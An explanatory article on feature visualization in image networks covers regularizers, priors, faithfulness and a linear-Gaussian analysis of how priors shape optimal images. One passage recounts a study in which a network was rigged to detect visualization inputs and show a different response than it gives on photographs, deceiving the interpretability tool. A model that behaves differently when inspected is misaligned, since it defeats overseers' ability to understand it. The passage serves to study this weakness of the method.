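# Naturalness and faithfulness in regularized feature visualization

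## What feature visualization is and why its images are regularized

Feature visualization is a family of methods for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, generates an image that activates it strongly, and treats the image as evidence of what the part responds to. The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes feature visualization as a search for the same kind of "preferred stimuli" in artificial networks.

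An image network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. A neuron is one of these numbers at one position in the image. A channel is the grid of numbers that a single detector produces across all positions. A class output is the score that the last layer gives to a label such as "bell pepper". A *unit* is whichever of these parts of the network the researcher wants to visualize.

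Neurons are not always good units to visualize, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which shaped most later work, showed a neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Many researchers therefore now visualize *sparse autoencoder features*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active elements at a time. Each element, or feature, corresponds to a direction in those activations, and this direction often matches a single concept better than a neuron does. *SALVE* (2025) applies feature visualization to these features in much the same way as to neurons, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends it to features inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

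The simplest way to study a unit, which requires no synthesis, is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, its *natural exemplars*. Many researchers look at the top nine. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues list the weaknesses of this method: the most informative image may not be in the collection, the top nine may show only one of several things the unit responds to, and a photograph contains many things at once. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from that photograph whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues saw this as a reason to synthesize images, since optimization can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Whether it does depends on the method's *prior*, meaning anything in the method that favors some images over others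 regardless of the unit.

### From noise to image

The problem underlying feature visualization is to find the input that maximizes a unit's activation. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009 as *activation maximization*. The usual method is gradient ascent on the pixels.

1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
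3. Compute, for every color value of every pixel, how much the activation would change if that value changed slightly. These numbers together form the gradient. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed.

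With $x_t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $a(x_t)$ for the unit's activation on it and $\epsilon$ for the step size, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

This climb is not guaranteed to reach the highest possible activation, because the landscape has many local peaks. The final image also depends on when the optimization is stopped. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most images in the 2017 article, and they remarked that results seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially.

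The choice of target also affects the image. For a class output, one can maximize either the raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of competing classes, and Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the raw scores. But raw scores have a drawback too. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest", an antelope, will probably also strongly activate "impala", another antelope, so it may not show what is peculiar to the hartebeest unit.

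### What the plain procedure yields

Gradient ascent run exactly as described mostly fails to give a usable picture. The survey shows the result for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier from the early 2010s. The unit's activation is high and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a human viewer sees colored static. Such fine pixel-scale texture, called *high-frequency patterns*, dominates unregularized visualizations. According to Olah and colleagues, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear if the ascent runs long enough, but it is buried under the texture. They traced the patterns in part to the way some layers downsample the image.

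These pictures are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The two differ mainly in their starting point. Ascent from random noise produces what the survey calls fooling examples, images that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. If ascent starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can produce an image that still looks like the school bus but that the network labels "ostrich".

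The problem persists in newer networks than those on which researchers first described it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimizes images toward concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that researchers fit to a human concept such as "car". It reports that the naive version still often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

In an undated essay, Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on understandable AI, avoids calling the patterns noise, because the word would imply that they only hide the unit's real function. If photographs contain no such patterns, a classifier could not rely on them in ordinary use, but according to the essay, nobody has conclusively proven that photographs lack them.

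### The spectrum of regularization

Every method that gives readable pictures adds a prior. The prior is a *regularizer* when it is a penalty in the objective or an operation on the image at each step. In 2017 Olah and colleagues ordered these methods by how strongly they constrain the image.

Unregularized search is at the weak end of the spectrum and produces adversarial-looking images. Frequency penalties come next. They directly reduce fine texture, for example by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or blurring the image slightly at each step, but they also suppress legitimate fine detail such as edges. Transformation robustness follows. The computer randomly shifts, rotates or scales the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

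Learned priors constrain the image much more. They use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This model may be a *generator*, a network that turns a code (a list of numbers) into a realistic image, in which case the ascent adjusts the code instead of the pixels. Or it may be a model that computes at each step how to make the current image more probable as a photograph. Learned priors give the most photorealistic visualizations, but Olah and colleagues warned that a viewer may be unable to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the prior.

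Choosing natural exemplars from a collection of existing photographs imposes the strictest prior, because it rules out every image outside that collection.

Weak regularization keeps out misleading correlations, but the resulting images have little to do with the inputs the network is used on. Strong regularization makes the images realistic but reintroduces the correlations. If two things always appear together in a dataset, it has no examples of them apart, and a good enough model of that dataset is unlikely to generate any. Preconditioning, a popular technique, has no clear place on the spectrum from weak to strong regularization. It changes the coordinates of the search, and therefore the path of the ascent, but does not move the optima of the objective. Olah and colleagues were not certain whether it regularizes.

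Later papers kept this spectrum but disagreed about where on it the regularizer starts to obscure what the network contributed to the image. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) located the problem at learned priors. It argued that frequency penalties and random transformations depend only on the network under study, whereas a generator's contribution can't be separated from the network's. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) raises the same objection to generative models. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that any penalty amounts to an implicit prior over images, so even a simple smoothness term affects the result. This seems right, and it means that a blur and a generator differ in degree. In practice, though, most viewers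 will recognize when an image is too smooth, but they can easily mistake a well-drawn, irrelevant background for evidence about the unit.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Authors usually express the worry about priors by asking whether a visualization is *faithful* to the unit. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and at least three claims need separating:

- The image strongly activates the unit.
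- The image shows what drives the unit on natural images.
- Each visible element of the image contributes to the activation.

Strong activation is the easiest form of faithfulness to establish and the least informative. Zhou and colleagues define faithfulness as concentration on inputs that strongly activate the unit. They compared three methods with very different priors, using 100 sparse autoencoder features of the vision model DINOv3, and tuned each method to a similar level of activation (averages of 16.51, 15.34 and 16.20). By this standard the three sets of images are about equally faithful, although they look nothing alike. The standard also favors the unreadable images from the plain procedure, and Zhou and colleagues concede that maximizing faithfulness so defined may drive images toward high-frequency noise.

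An image can activate a unit strongly and still misrepresent how the unit behaves on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by wiring a six-unit circuit into GoogLeNet. One of the six units was a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy on held-out images. The circuit passed on the response of a feather unit when the input was a photograph and that of a donut unit when it was a visualization in progress. Feature visualization of the circuit's output therefore shows a donut, although on photographs the output ignores donuts and responds to feathers. When they applied the same manipulation to the entire last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They manipulated the network deliberately and with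 full access to it, a situation they considered rarely plausible, but they also reported that visualizations and photographs take largely different paths through ordinary networks.

The claim about visible elements is the most demanding, and readers tend to assume it when they look at a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), who introduced generator networks as a prior in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, considered a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. They reasoned that if an image synthesized for the unit also contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to that context.

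The inference holds only if the search would have left out the grass had it not helped activate the unit. This is doubtful with a generator, because a change in the code alters many pixels together, and a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may produce the lawn along with the mower. Even if the grass had no effect on the unit, the image would still activate it strongly because of the mower, and the grass would reflect the generator's training. To find out whether the grass matters, one would have to replace it with, say, a concrete floor and measure the activation again.

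The 2019 survey describes a check of this kind on a network that writes captions. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees without any birds. They then erased the bird by hand from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The edited photograph confirmed the defect that the synthetic images had suggested.

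Görgün and colleagues judge faithfulness by the elements in the image. Their example is a neuron that detects a facial feature of animals. Animals in photographs often stand on grass, so channels that respond to grass are active at the same time. Ordinary activation maximization does nothing to discourage these channels, so irrelevant features enter the image and, in their view, make it less faithful. Fel and colleagues instead call a visualization faithful when it depends only on the network under study. This definition concerns the ingredients of the method, and an image could satisfy it while meeting none of the three claims above. A paper that reports "more faithful" images may therefore be reporting higher activations, less clutter or the absence of a generator, and the reader has to check which, and on what inputs.

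### Does readability come from the network?

Offert (2017) raised a more basic doubt about readability in *"I know it when I see it"*, arguing that an intuitive grasp of a machine learning model always rests on two rounds of "pre-interpretation". The first reduces a space of very many dimensions to something a person can look at. The second is regularization, which re-expresses the unit in terms of natural images because the plain search gives patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. The state inside the network may correspond to no human concept, in which case any picture of it is at best an analogy. Offert recommended showing many images rather than letting a single one stand for an internal state.

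An example from Olah and colleagues supports the advice. Their single image for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. When they added a term that made several images for the same unit differ from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this; one showed a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. But the added term is also a prior, and Olah and colleagues noted that it can make unrelated details appear, including eyes.

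Researchers also select for readability when they tune their methods. Explainable Intelligent Systems points out in its essay that researchers keep a change to the procedure only if it makes the pictures more intelligible, and concludes that intelligible pictures are poor evidence that the network is intelligible. Nguyen and colleagues reported doing this in 2016. They tried random settings and chose those that gave the highest-quality images. They also found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its image was.

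The argument for regularization, however, is that an image nobody can interpret explains nothing, no matter how strongly it activates the unit. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues grant that the network's response to static is intriguing and matters for security, but they want to confine the search to interpretable images because other images limit what we can learn about the unit's purpose. Zhou and colleagues add that a vision network trained on natural images is reasonably described in terms of natural images, and that translating its features into words would lose whatever is hard to verbalize. They do not equate interpretability with realism, and they admit that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that is relevant to the model but does not look natural.

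Offert could accept most of this, since he never denied that regularized images are useful. The remaining empirical dispute is over how much of the discarded texture also drives the unit on real photographs. If very little does, regularization removes a distraction, but if a good deal does, the readable image omits part of what drives the unit, and viewers can't tell this by looking at it.

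## How a prior changes the optimal image

For a real network, only experiments can show how much of the discarded texture drives a unit's response to photographs. But when the unit and prior are simple enough, we can calculate what the prior adds to the image and what it removes. The calculation uses the fact that a penalty on images also defines a probability distribution over images.

### Penalties as probabilities

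Write $s(x)$ for the unit's activation on an image $x$, $R(x)$ for the penalty and $\lambda$ for the penalty's weight. A regularized search looks for the image that maximizes

$$s(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The exponential function rises whenever its argument rises, so the same image also maximizes

$$\exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big) = \exp\big(s(x)\big)\,\exp\big(-\lambda R(x)\big)$$

Dividing this by its total over all images gives a probability distribution if the total is finite, which it is when pixel values are bounded. The regularized search therefore finds the distribution's mode, its most probable image. The second factor, $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$, is the implicit prior that Zhou and colleagues attribute to every penalty.

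In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give a stricter version for class outputs, where $s(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the class. With a prior $p(x)$ over images, Bayes' rule makes the mode the most probable image given the class. The raw scores that many researchers maximize do not fit this reading because the exponential of a raw score is not a probability. The search still finds a mode for raw scores, but calling the second factor a prior is closer to an analogy.

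The survey also writes the search as an update rule with a term for each influence on the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is the class, $\epsilon_1$ is the size of the step toward that class, and $\epsilon_2$ is the size of the step toward images that are probable under the prior. The noise keeps the search moving among different images, whereas without it the search would climb to a mode and stay there.

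Setting $\epsilon_2$ and the noise to zero gives the plain procedure. It also has a prior, which makes all images equally probable, so static is as likely as a photograph. L2 decay, another simple regularizer, shrinks every pixel value slightly toward the average at each step. This corresponds to a Gaussian prior, in which each pixel's value follows a bell curve and pixels are uncorrelated. According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring at each step amounts to an L2 penalty that varies with frequency. Such a penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior that allows less variation in fine detail than in coarse shapes.

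The equivalence is exact for a penalty but looser for an operation on the image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that operations are strictly more expressive than penalties, so a given operation may have no matching function $R$. They still treat blurring, shifting and rotating as simple stand-ins for $p(x)$. The equivalence does not cover preconditioning, because preconditioning does not move the optima.

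### A linear unit with a Gaussian prior

Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the components of the image $x$, $s(x) = w \cdot x$. A component may be a pixel value, the strength of a pattern at some frequency, or the amount of some object in the picture, each measured from its average. Each weight in $w$ is the change in activation per unit change in the corresponding component.

Suppose also that the prior is Gaussian with covariance $C$. The entry $C_{ii}$ is the variance of component $i$, and $C_{ij}$ measures how components $i$ and $j$ vary together. The matching penalty is

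$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top} C^{-1} x$$

If the components are uncorrelated, this is half the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its variance. Unusual deviations therefore cost more than common ones. At the maximum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero:

$$w - \lambda C^{-1} x = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^{*} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, C w$$

The optimal image is not $w$ but $w$ multiplied by the prior's covariance. For a single component,

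$$x^{*}_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big( C_{ii}\, w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}\, w_j \Big)$$

The first term is the unit's sensitivity to component $i$, scaled by how much that component varies under the prior. The sum after it comes from other components that affect the unit and that the prior links to component $i$. This sum can be large even when $w_i$ is zero, and the image then contains component $i$ even though it has no effect on the unit.

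The penalty's weight $\lambda$ appears only as an overall factor, so for a linear unit, lowering it raises the image's contrast without changing its content. Reducing the prior's share of that content requires a different $C$. With L2 decay, $C$ is proportional to the identity matrix, and the image shows the unit's weights themselves.

Lawn mowers and grass make a convenient illustration. The numbers in this example and the next are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no published source. Let the first component be the amount of mower in the picture and the second the amount of grass, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation across photographs be 0.8. The unit responds only to mowers, so $w = (1, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$,

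$$x^{*} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The image contains grass at 0.8 only because of the prior, since grass has no effect on the unit. Erasing the grass would leave the activation at 1 but raise the penalty from 0.5 to 1.39, because a mower without grass is rarer under this prior than a mower on a lawn.

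The prior in this example describes the photographs accurately, so a better model of natural images would not remove the grass. A less accurate prior could add more. For example, if mowers and grass had a correlation of 0.95 in a generator's training photographs, the image would show grass at 0.95, and the extra 0.15 would reflect neither the unit nor photographs in general.

The second example, on fine texture, has two uncorrelated patterns, a coarse one at frequency 1 and a fine one at frequency 8. Their power (their variance across images) falls as $1/f^2$, so their variances are 1 and 1/64. The unit is three times as sensitive to the fine pattern, so $w = (1, 3)$.

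| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the unit | 1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation in natural images | 1 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation it contributes to the activation | 1 | 0.375 |
| Strength in the optimal image, with $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 0.047 |

With L2 decay instead of the $1/f^2$ prior, the image would show the coarse pattern at strength 1 and the fine pattern at strength 3. Fine texture would then make up nine-tenths of the image's energy (squared strength), much as in unregularized visualizations. With the $1/f^2$ prior, the fine pattern has about 0.2 percent of the energy, and few viewers would notice it.

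Neither image shows how much each pattern contributes to the unit's activation on photographs. Natural images contain little fine detail at this frequency, so the coarse pattern accounts for most of the variation in activation, as the regularized image suggests. But the fine pattern accounts for 12 percent of the variance. Viewers can't see this contribution directly in the regularized image, because they would have to divide the fine pattern's strength by its standard deviation in natural images ($0.047 / 0.125 = 0.375$).

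### Weights and patterns in brain imaging

In brain imaging, researchers use the product $Cw$ to correct a common misreading of linear models. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) considers classifiers that infer a mental state from many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes. It shows that a channel can have a large weight when the brain region under it is not involved in the task, and a small weight when the region is involved. People often take a large weight as a sign of involvement, and the paper gives the example of a surgeon who might cut in the wrong place as a result.

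Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and distinguish them from an activation pattern, which indicates how strongly the extracted signal is present in each channel. For a classifier with one output, the pattern is

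$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data. This is the same as the covariance between each channel and the classifier's output. In the heartbeat example the pattern is 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second. The correction remains in use: *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to the weights of classifiers trained on connections between brain regions.

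If the prior's covariance matches that of natural images, the regularized image of a linear unit is exactly such a pattern. It shows which components of photographs rise and fall with the unit's activation. Grass belongs in the image for a mower unit because photographs with more grass activate the unit more on average.

Whether the weights or the pattern is more useful depends on the question. Haufe and colleagues wanted to know where in the data a signal appears, which the weights can't show. Someone who visualizes a unit usually wants to know what would change its activation. For a linear unit, the weights show this directly, while the pattern can be misleading.

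The pattern can also leave out something that affects the unit's activation. For example, a unit might subtract the brightness of the surroundings from the brightness of a spot, so that overall lighting cancels out. If the spot's own brightness varies independently of the lighting, this is the heartbeat example with lighting in place of the heartbeat. The regularized image shows a bright spot on a neutral background, so a viewer would not learn that darkening the background activates the unit as much as brightening the spot.

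Haufe and colleagues note that weights can substitute for patterns only when the channels are uncorrelated. The frequency example shows that the channels must also have equal variances. Its two components are uncorrelated, but the ratio of fine to coarse in the image is 1/64 of the ratio in the weights.

### The closest distribution to natural images

So far the prior has been whatever a penalty implies. Zhou and colleagues instead start by asking which set of images would best show a unit's influence. They look for a distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images while the unit responds strongly to images drawn from $q$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

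There are two ways to require a strong response. One is a hard constraint, where every image's response must exceed a threshold. The distribution closest to $p$ is then $p$ with all weaker images removed and the rest kept in their natural proportions. Picking natural exemplars from a collection approximates this.

A soft constraint demands only that the mean activation reach a level $m$. The closest distribution is then

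$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, \exp(\beta s(x))}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ is the average of $\exp(\beta s(x))$ over natural images and makes the probabilities add up to one. No image is excluded. Each keeps its natural probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply the factor grows, and since the mean activation rises with $\beta$, a one-dimensional search finds the value that gives $m$.

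The proof is short. For any distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is the mean activation under $q$. If $q$ meets the requirement, the last two terms together come to at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. The first term is never negative and vanishes only when $q$ equals $q_\beta$. No other distribution that meets the requirement is therefore as close to $p$, and the smallest possible divergence is $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$.

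In the linear-Gaussian case this cost has a simple form. Across natural images the activation has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 = w^{\top} C w$, which gives $\log Z(\beta) = \beta^2 \sigma^2 / 2$. The mean activation under $q_\beta$ is the derivative of this with respect to $\beta$, namely $\beta \sigma^2$, so reaching $m$ takes $\beta = m/\sigma^2$. Substituting,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) = \frac{m^2}{\sigma^2} - \frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

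The penalty grows with the square of the required activation. For a mean activation of five natural standard deviations it is 12.5 nats, the same as for restricting the images to a set that contains about one in 270,000 natural images.

Reaching the same mean with a hard constraint requires a larger KL divergence from the prior. In the Gaussian case, the threshold must lie at about 4.81 standard deviations, and the divergence is 14.1 nats. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at equal mean activation, the divergence under the soft constraint is never larger than under the hard one, because the truncated distribution also meets the soft constraint and $q_\beta$ has the smallest divergence of all distributions that do.

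They also object that hard constraints favor images that barely pass. Activations far above a high threshold are much rarer than those just above it, so most selected images are close to the threshold, and a small change in it replaces many of them. In the Gaussian example, raising the required mean from 5 to 5.1 standard deviations moves about 41 percent of the probability under the hard constraint and 4 percent under the soft one.

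A finite collection of photographs may also lack examples of very high activation. If activations were Gaussian, only about one photograph in 3.5 million would be more than five standard deviations above the mean, so a collection of a million would probably contain none. Replacing the cutoff with soft weights does not solve this. Zhou and colleagues show that as $\beta$ grows, the weights concentrate on the few photographs in the collection with the highest activations.

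These results are a good reason to use the soft constraint to stay close to natural images, but they do not show that the resulting images are better evidence about what drives the unit. For a linear unit and a Gaussian $p$, the distribution $q_\beta$ is the natural distribution shifted by $\beta C w$, with the same covariance. When the shift is five standard deviations of mower, the images also contain four standard deviations of grass on average. Shifting by the same amount of mower and no grass would give the same mean activation, but the divergence from the natural distribution would be 34.7 nats instead of 12.5, so minimizing the divergence keeps the grass.

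Any further term in the objective is added to $\beta s(x)$ in the exponent. Zhou and colleagues consider methods that also reward a class score or a match with a text description. If the target for this added reward is higher than $q_\beta$ already achieves, meeting it must change the distribution, even if the unit's mean activation stays the same. The added term is another prior because it favors some images for reasons unrelated to the unit.

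### Why the most probable image is unlike a typical one

The mode of $q_\beta$ is the image that maximizes $\beta s(x) + \log p(x)$. Finding it is a regularized search with penalty $-\log p(x)$ and weight $\lambda = 1/\beta$. An ordinary penalty is a crude substitute for $-\log p(x)$, but even with the correct penalty, the search would return one mode rather than a typical image.

The difference is very large when images have many components. If an image has $d$ independent components, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mode is the point where every component is zero. A single component is more likely to be near zero than near any other value, but when $d$ is large, it is practically impossible for all of them to be near zero at once. Almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mode. Zhou and colleagues give an upper bound of $\exp(-9d/64)$ on the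 probability that a sample lies within half that distance of the mode.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If we measure images in independent components scaled to unit variance, typical images lie at a distance of about 388 from the mode, which is a blank image of average color. The optimal image for a linear unit at five standard deviations of activation lies at a distance of 5 from that blank image. It contains what correlates with the unit and almost none of the other detail in a photograph.

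Zhou and colleagues call this typical-set mismatch. They argue that the single optimized image can be a kind of super-stimulus, with extreme activation but little resemblance to the inputs that normally activate the unit. Adding a little randomness to the optimization does not help, because the results then scatter around the same mode. The scatter would have to be of order $\sqrt{d}$ to reach typical images, and the procedure would then amount to sampling. This partly motivates their sampler, which uses a diffusion prior.

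The objection is right about resemblance to photographs, but in the linear-Gaussian case an atypical image can be just as informative. The mode there equals the average of all the samples, so it shows the whole systematic effect of requiring a high activation. A single sample looks more natural, but it mixes that effect with a lot of ordinary variation unrelated to the unit, which a viewer can misread. To separate the two, a viewer needs many samples and an idea of what images look like when high activation isn't required.

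### What changes in a real network

Units in deep networks are not linear, so the weights $w$ give way to the gradient $\nabla s(x)$, which differs from image to image. With the same Gaussian prior, any image at which the search can come to rest satisfies

$$x^{*} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, C\, \nabla s(x^{*})$$

The prior's covariance still multiplies the unit's sensitivity, but only the sensitivity at the final image. Several images may satisfy the equation, and the one the search reaches depends on where it starts. A smaller penalty weight $\lambda$ lets the search move further, into regions where the unit may respond to different things, so changing $\lambda$ can change the image's content as well as its contrast. Comparing images at several penalty weights can therefore be informative for a real unit, although it is useless for a linear one.

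Natural images are not Gaussian either. A covariance describes only how pairs of components vary together, but edges, objects and scenes involve many components at once. The Gaussian model also assumes that the average relation between mower and grass holds in extreme cases. Among real photographs, the strongest mower images might be close-ups with no room for a lawn. If so, an accurate model of $p$ would give less grass at high activations than the linear formula predicts.

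The simple relation between mode and average also no longer holds. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, an accurate model of photographs would give a distribution $q_\beta$ with separate clusters for animals and cars. A search for the mode would end in one cluster and miss the other. The average of the samples would be a blur of animal and car that might not activate the neuron at all. Individual samples would come from both clusters, in proportions that depend on how common each is among photographs and how strongly the neuron responds to it.

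## Frequency penalties and Fourier parameterizations

Photographs contain much more coarse structure than fine detail. The simplest priors rely only on this fact, and they either remove fine detail from the image during the ascent or slow its growth.

Both approaches are easiest to understand using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, an orientation, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). A pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel has a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel, the highest a pixel grid can represent.

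### Penalizing and blurring the image

Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced to this kind of work in 2015. With $x_{i,j}$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

The exponent $\beta$ determines how total variation penalizes edges. If a row of pixels goes from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the penalty with $\beta = 1$ is 1 for both a sharp edge and a gradual transition over ten pixels, because ten differences of 0.1 also add up to 1. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is still 1 for the sharp edge but only 0.1 for the gradual one, so it favors soft edges. Fine texture gets a high penalty with either exponent, such as 99 for a hundred pixels that alternate between black and white. Total variation with $\beta = 1$ can therefore keep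 an animal's outline while removing its fur.

The squared version multiplies the energy of a wave at frequency $f$ by roughly $4\pi^2 f^2$ when $f$ is low. The variances of the matching Gaussian prior fall as $1/f^2$, as in the earlier example with one coarse and one fine pattern.

Blurring has a similar effect without a penalty in the objective. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, alternated gradient steps with a Gaussian blur:

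$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{blur}\Big(x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\Big)$$

A blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by $b_f = \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2)$. Let $X_f$ be the wave's strength in the image and $W_f$ its weight in a linear unit. The image stops changing when each wave loses as much to the blur as it gains from the gradient:

$$X_f = b_f\,(X_f + \eta W_f) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X_f = \eta\,\frac{b_f}{1-b_f}\,W_f$$

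The same image maximizes the activation minus a quadratic penalty whose weight on each wave is proportional to $1/b_f - 1$. This penalty is nearly the same as squared total variation at low frequencies, but it penalizes the finest detail much more heavily. With a blur one pixel wide, the implied variance falls by a factor of about 2,700 between 0.05 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, compared with a factor of 100 for a $1/f^2$ spectrum.

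Blurring softens real edges because a sharp edge is a sum of waves of all frequencies that line up at one place, and removing the finest waves turns it into a ramp. In 2016 Tyka replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbors of similar color. This preserves strong edges better but still smooths faint texture. If a unit responds to fur or woven cloth, a viewer of the smoothed image can't tell whether the unit ignores texture or the filter removed it.

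The choice of settings also strongly affects the result. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of L2 decay, blurring and two operations that set unimportant pixels to zero, and kept four that complemented each other. One tends to give coarse patterns, another fine patterns, and a third a sparse set of important regions. They show all four for the same unit, the "gorilla" output of their classifier, so the differences came from the prior, apart from any due to the random starting points.

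### Blurring the gradient

In 2015 Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image. For a linear unit, each wave then follows

$$X_f \leftarrow X_f + \eta\, b_f W_f$$

If the image starts blank, blurring the gradient gives exactly the same result as blurring the image on the first step. After that the results differ, because blurring the image keeps reducing detail that has already built up, while blurring the gradient only slows how fast new detail is added. With gradient blurring, the wave at frequency $f$ has strength $t\eta b_f W_f$ after $t$ steps, and it keeps growing.

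Suppose a unit gives equal weight to two waves, one at 0.5 cycles per pixel and one at 0.05, and the blur is one pixel wide. With gradient blurring, the finer wave stays at about 1/130 the strength of the coarser one. With image blurring, that ratio gradually falls to 1/2,700. In a real network the gradient changes from step to step, so some fine patterns cancel out. Fine patterns that the gradient consistently reinforces still form, as *Feature Visualization* points out.

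Blurring the gradient is a form of preconditioning. It is equivalent to ordinary gradient ascent in coordinates where the high-frequency directions are stretched, so a step of the same size changes the image less along them.

### Ascent in whitened Fourier coordinates

A more systematic preconditioner uses coordinates in which the components of natural images are uncorrelated and equally variable. Such coordinates are called whitened. If $C$ is the covariance of natural images, we can write the image as $x = C^{1/2} z$ and run the ascent on $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $C^{1/2}\nabla s(x)$. A step in $z$ therefore changes the image by

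$$\Delta x = C^{1/2}\,\big(\eta\, C^{1/2}\,\nabla s(x)\big) = \eta\, C\, \nabla s(x)$$

The Fourier transform provides a practical way to remove correlations between pixels. If neighboring pixels are correlated in the same way everywhere in the image, the Fourier components are uncorrelated, and each one only needs to be scaled by its typical magnitude in photographs. Colors need separate treatment because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measured these correlations in the training set and removed them with a change of color coordinates.

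The objective has the same optima in any coordinates, which is the usual argument that preconditioning is not a prior. The argument holds only if the ascent reaches an optimum and would have reached the same one without the preconditioner.

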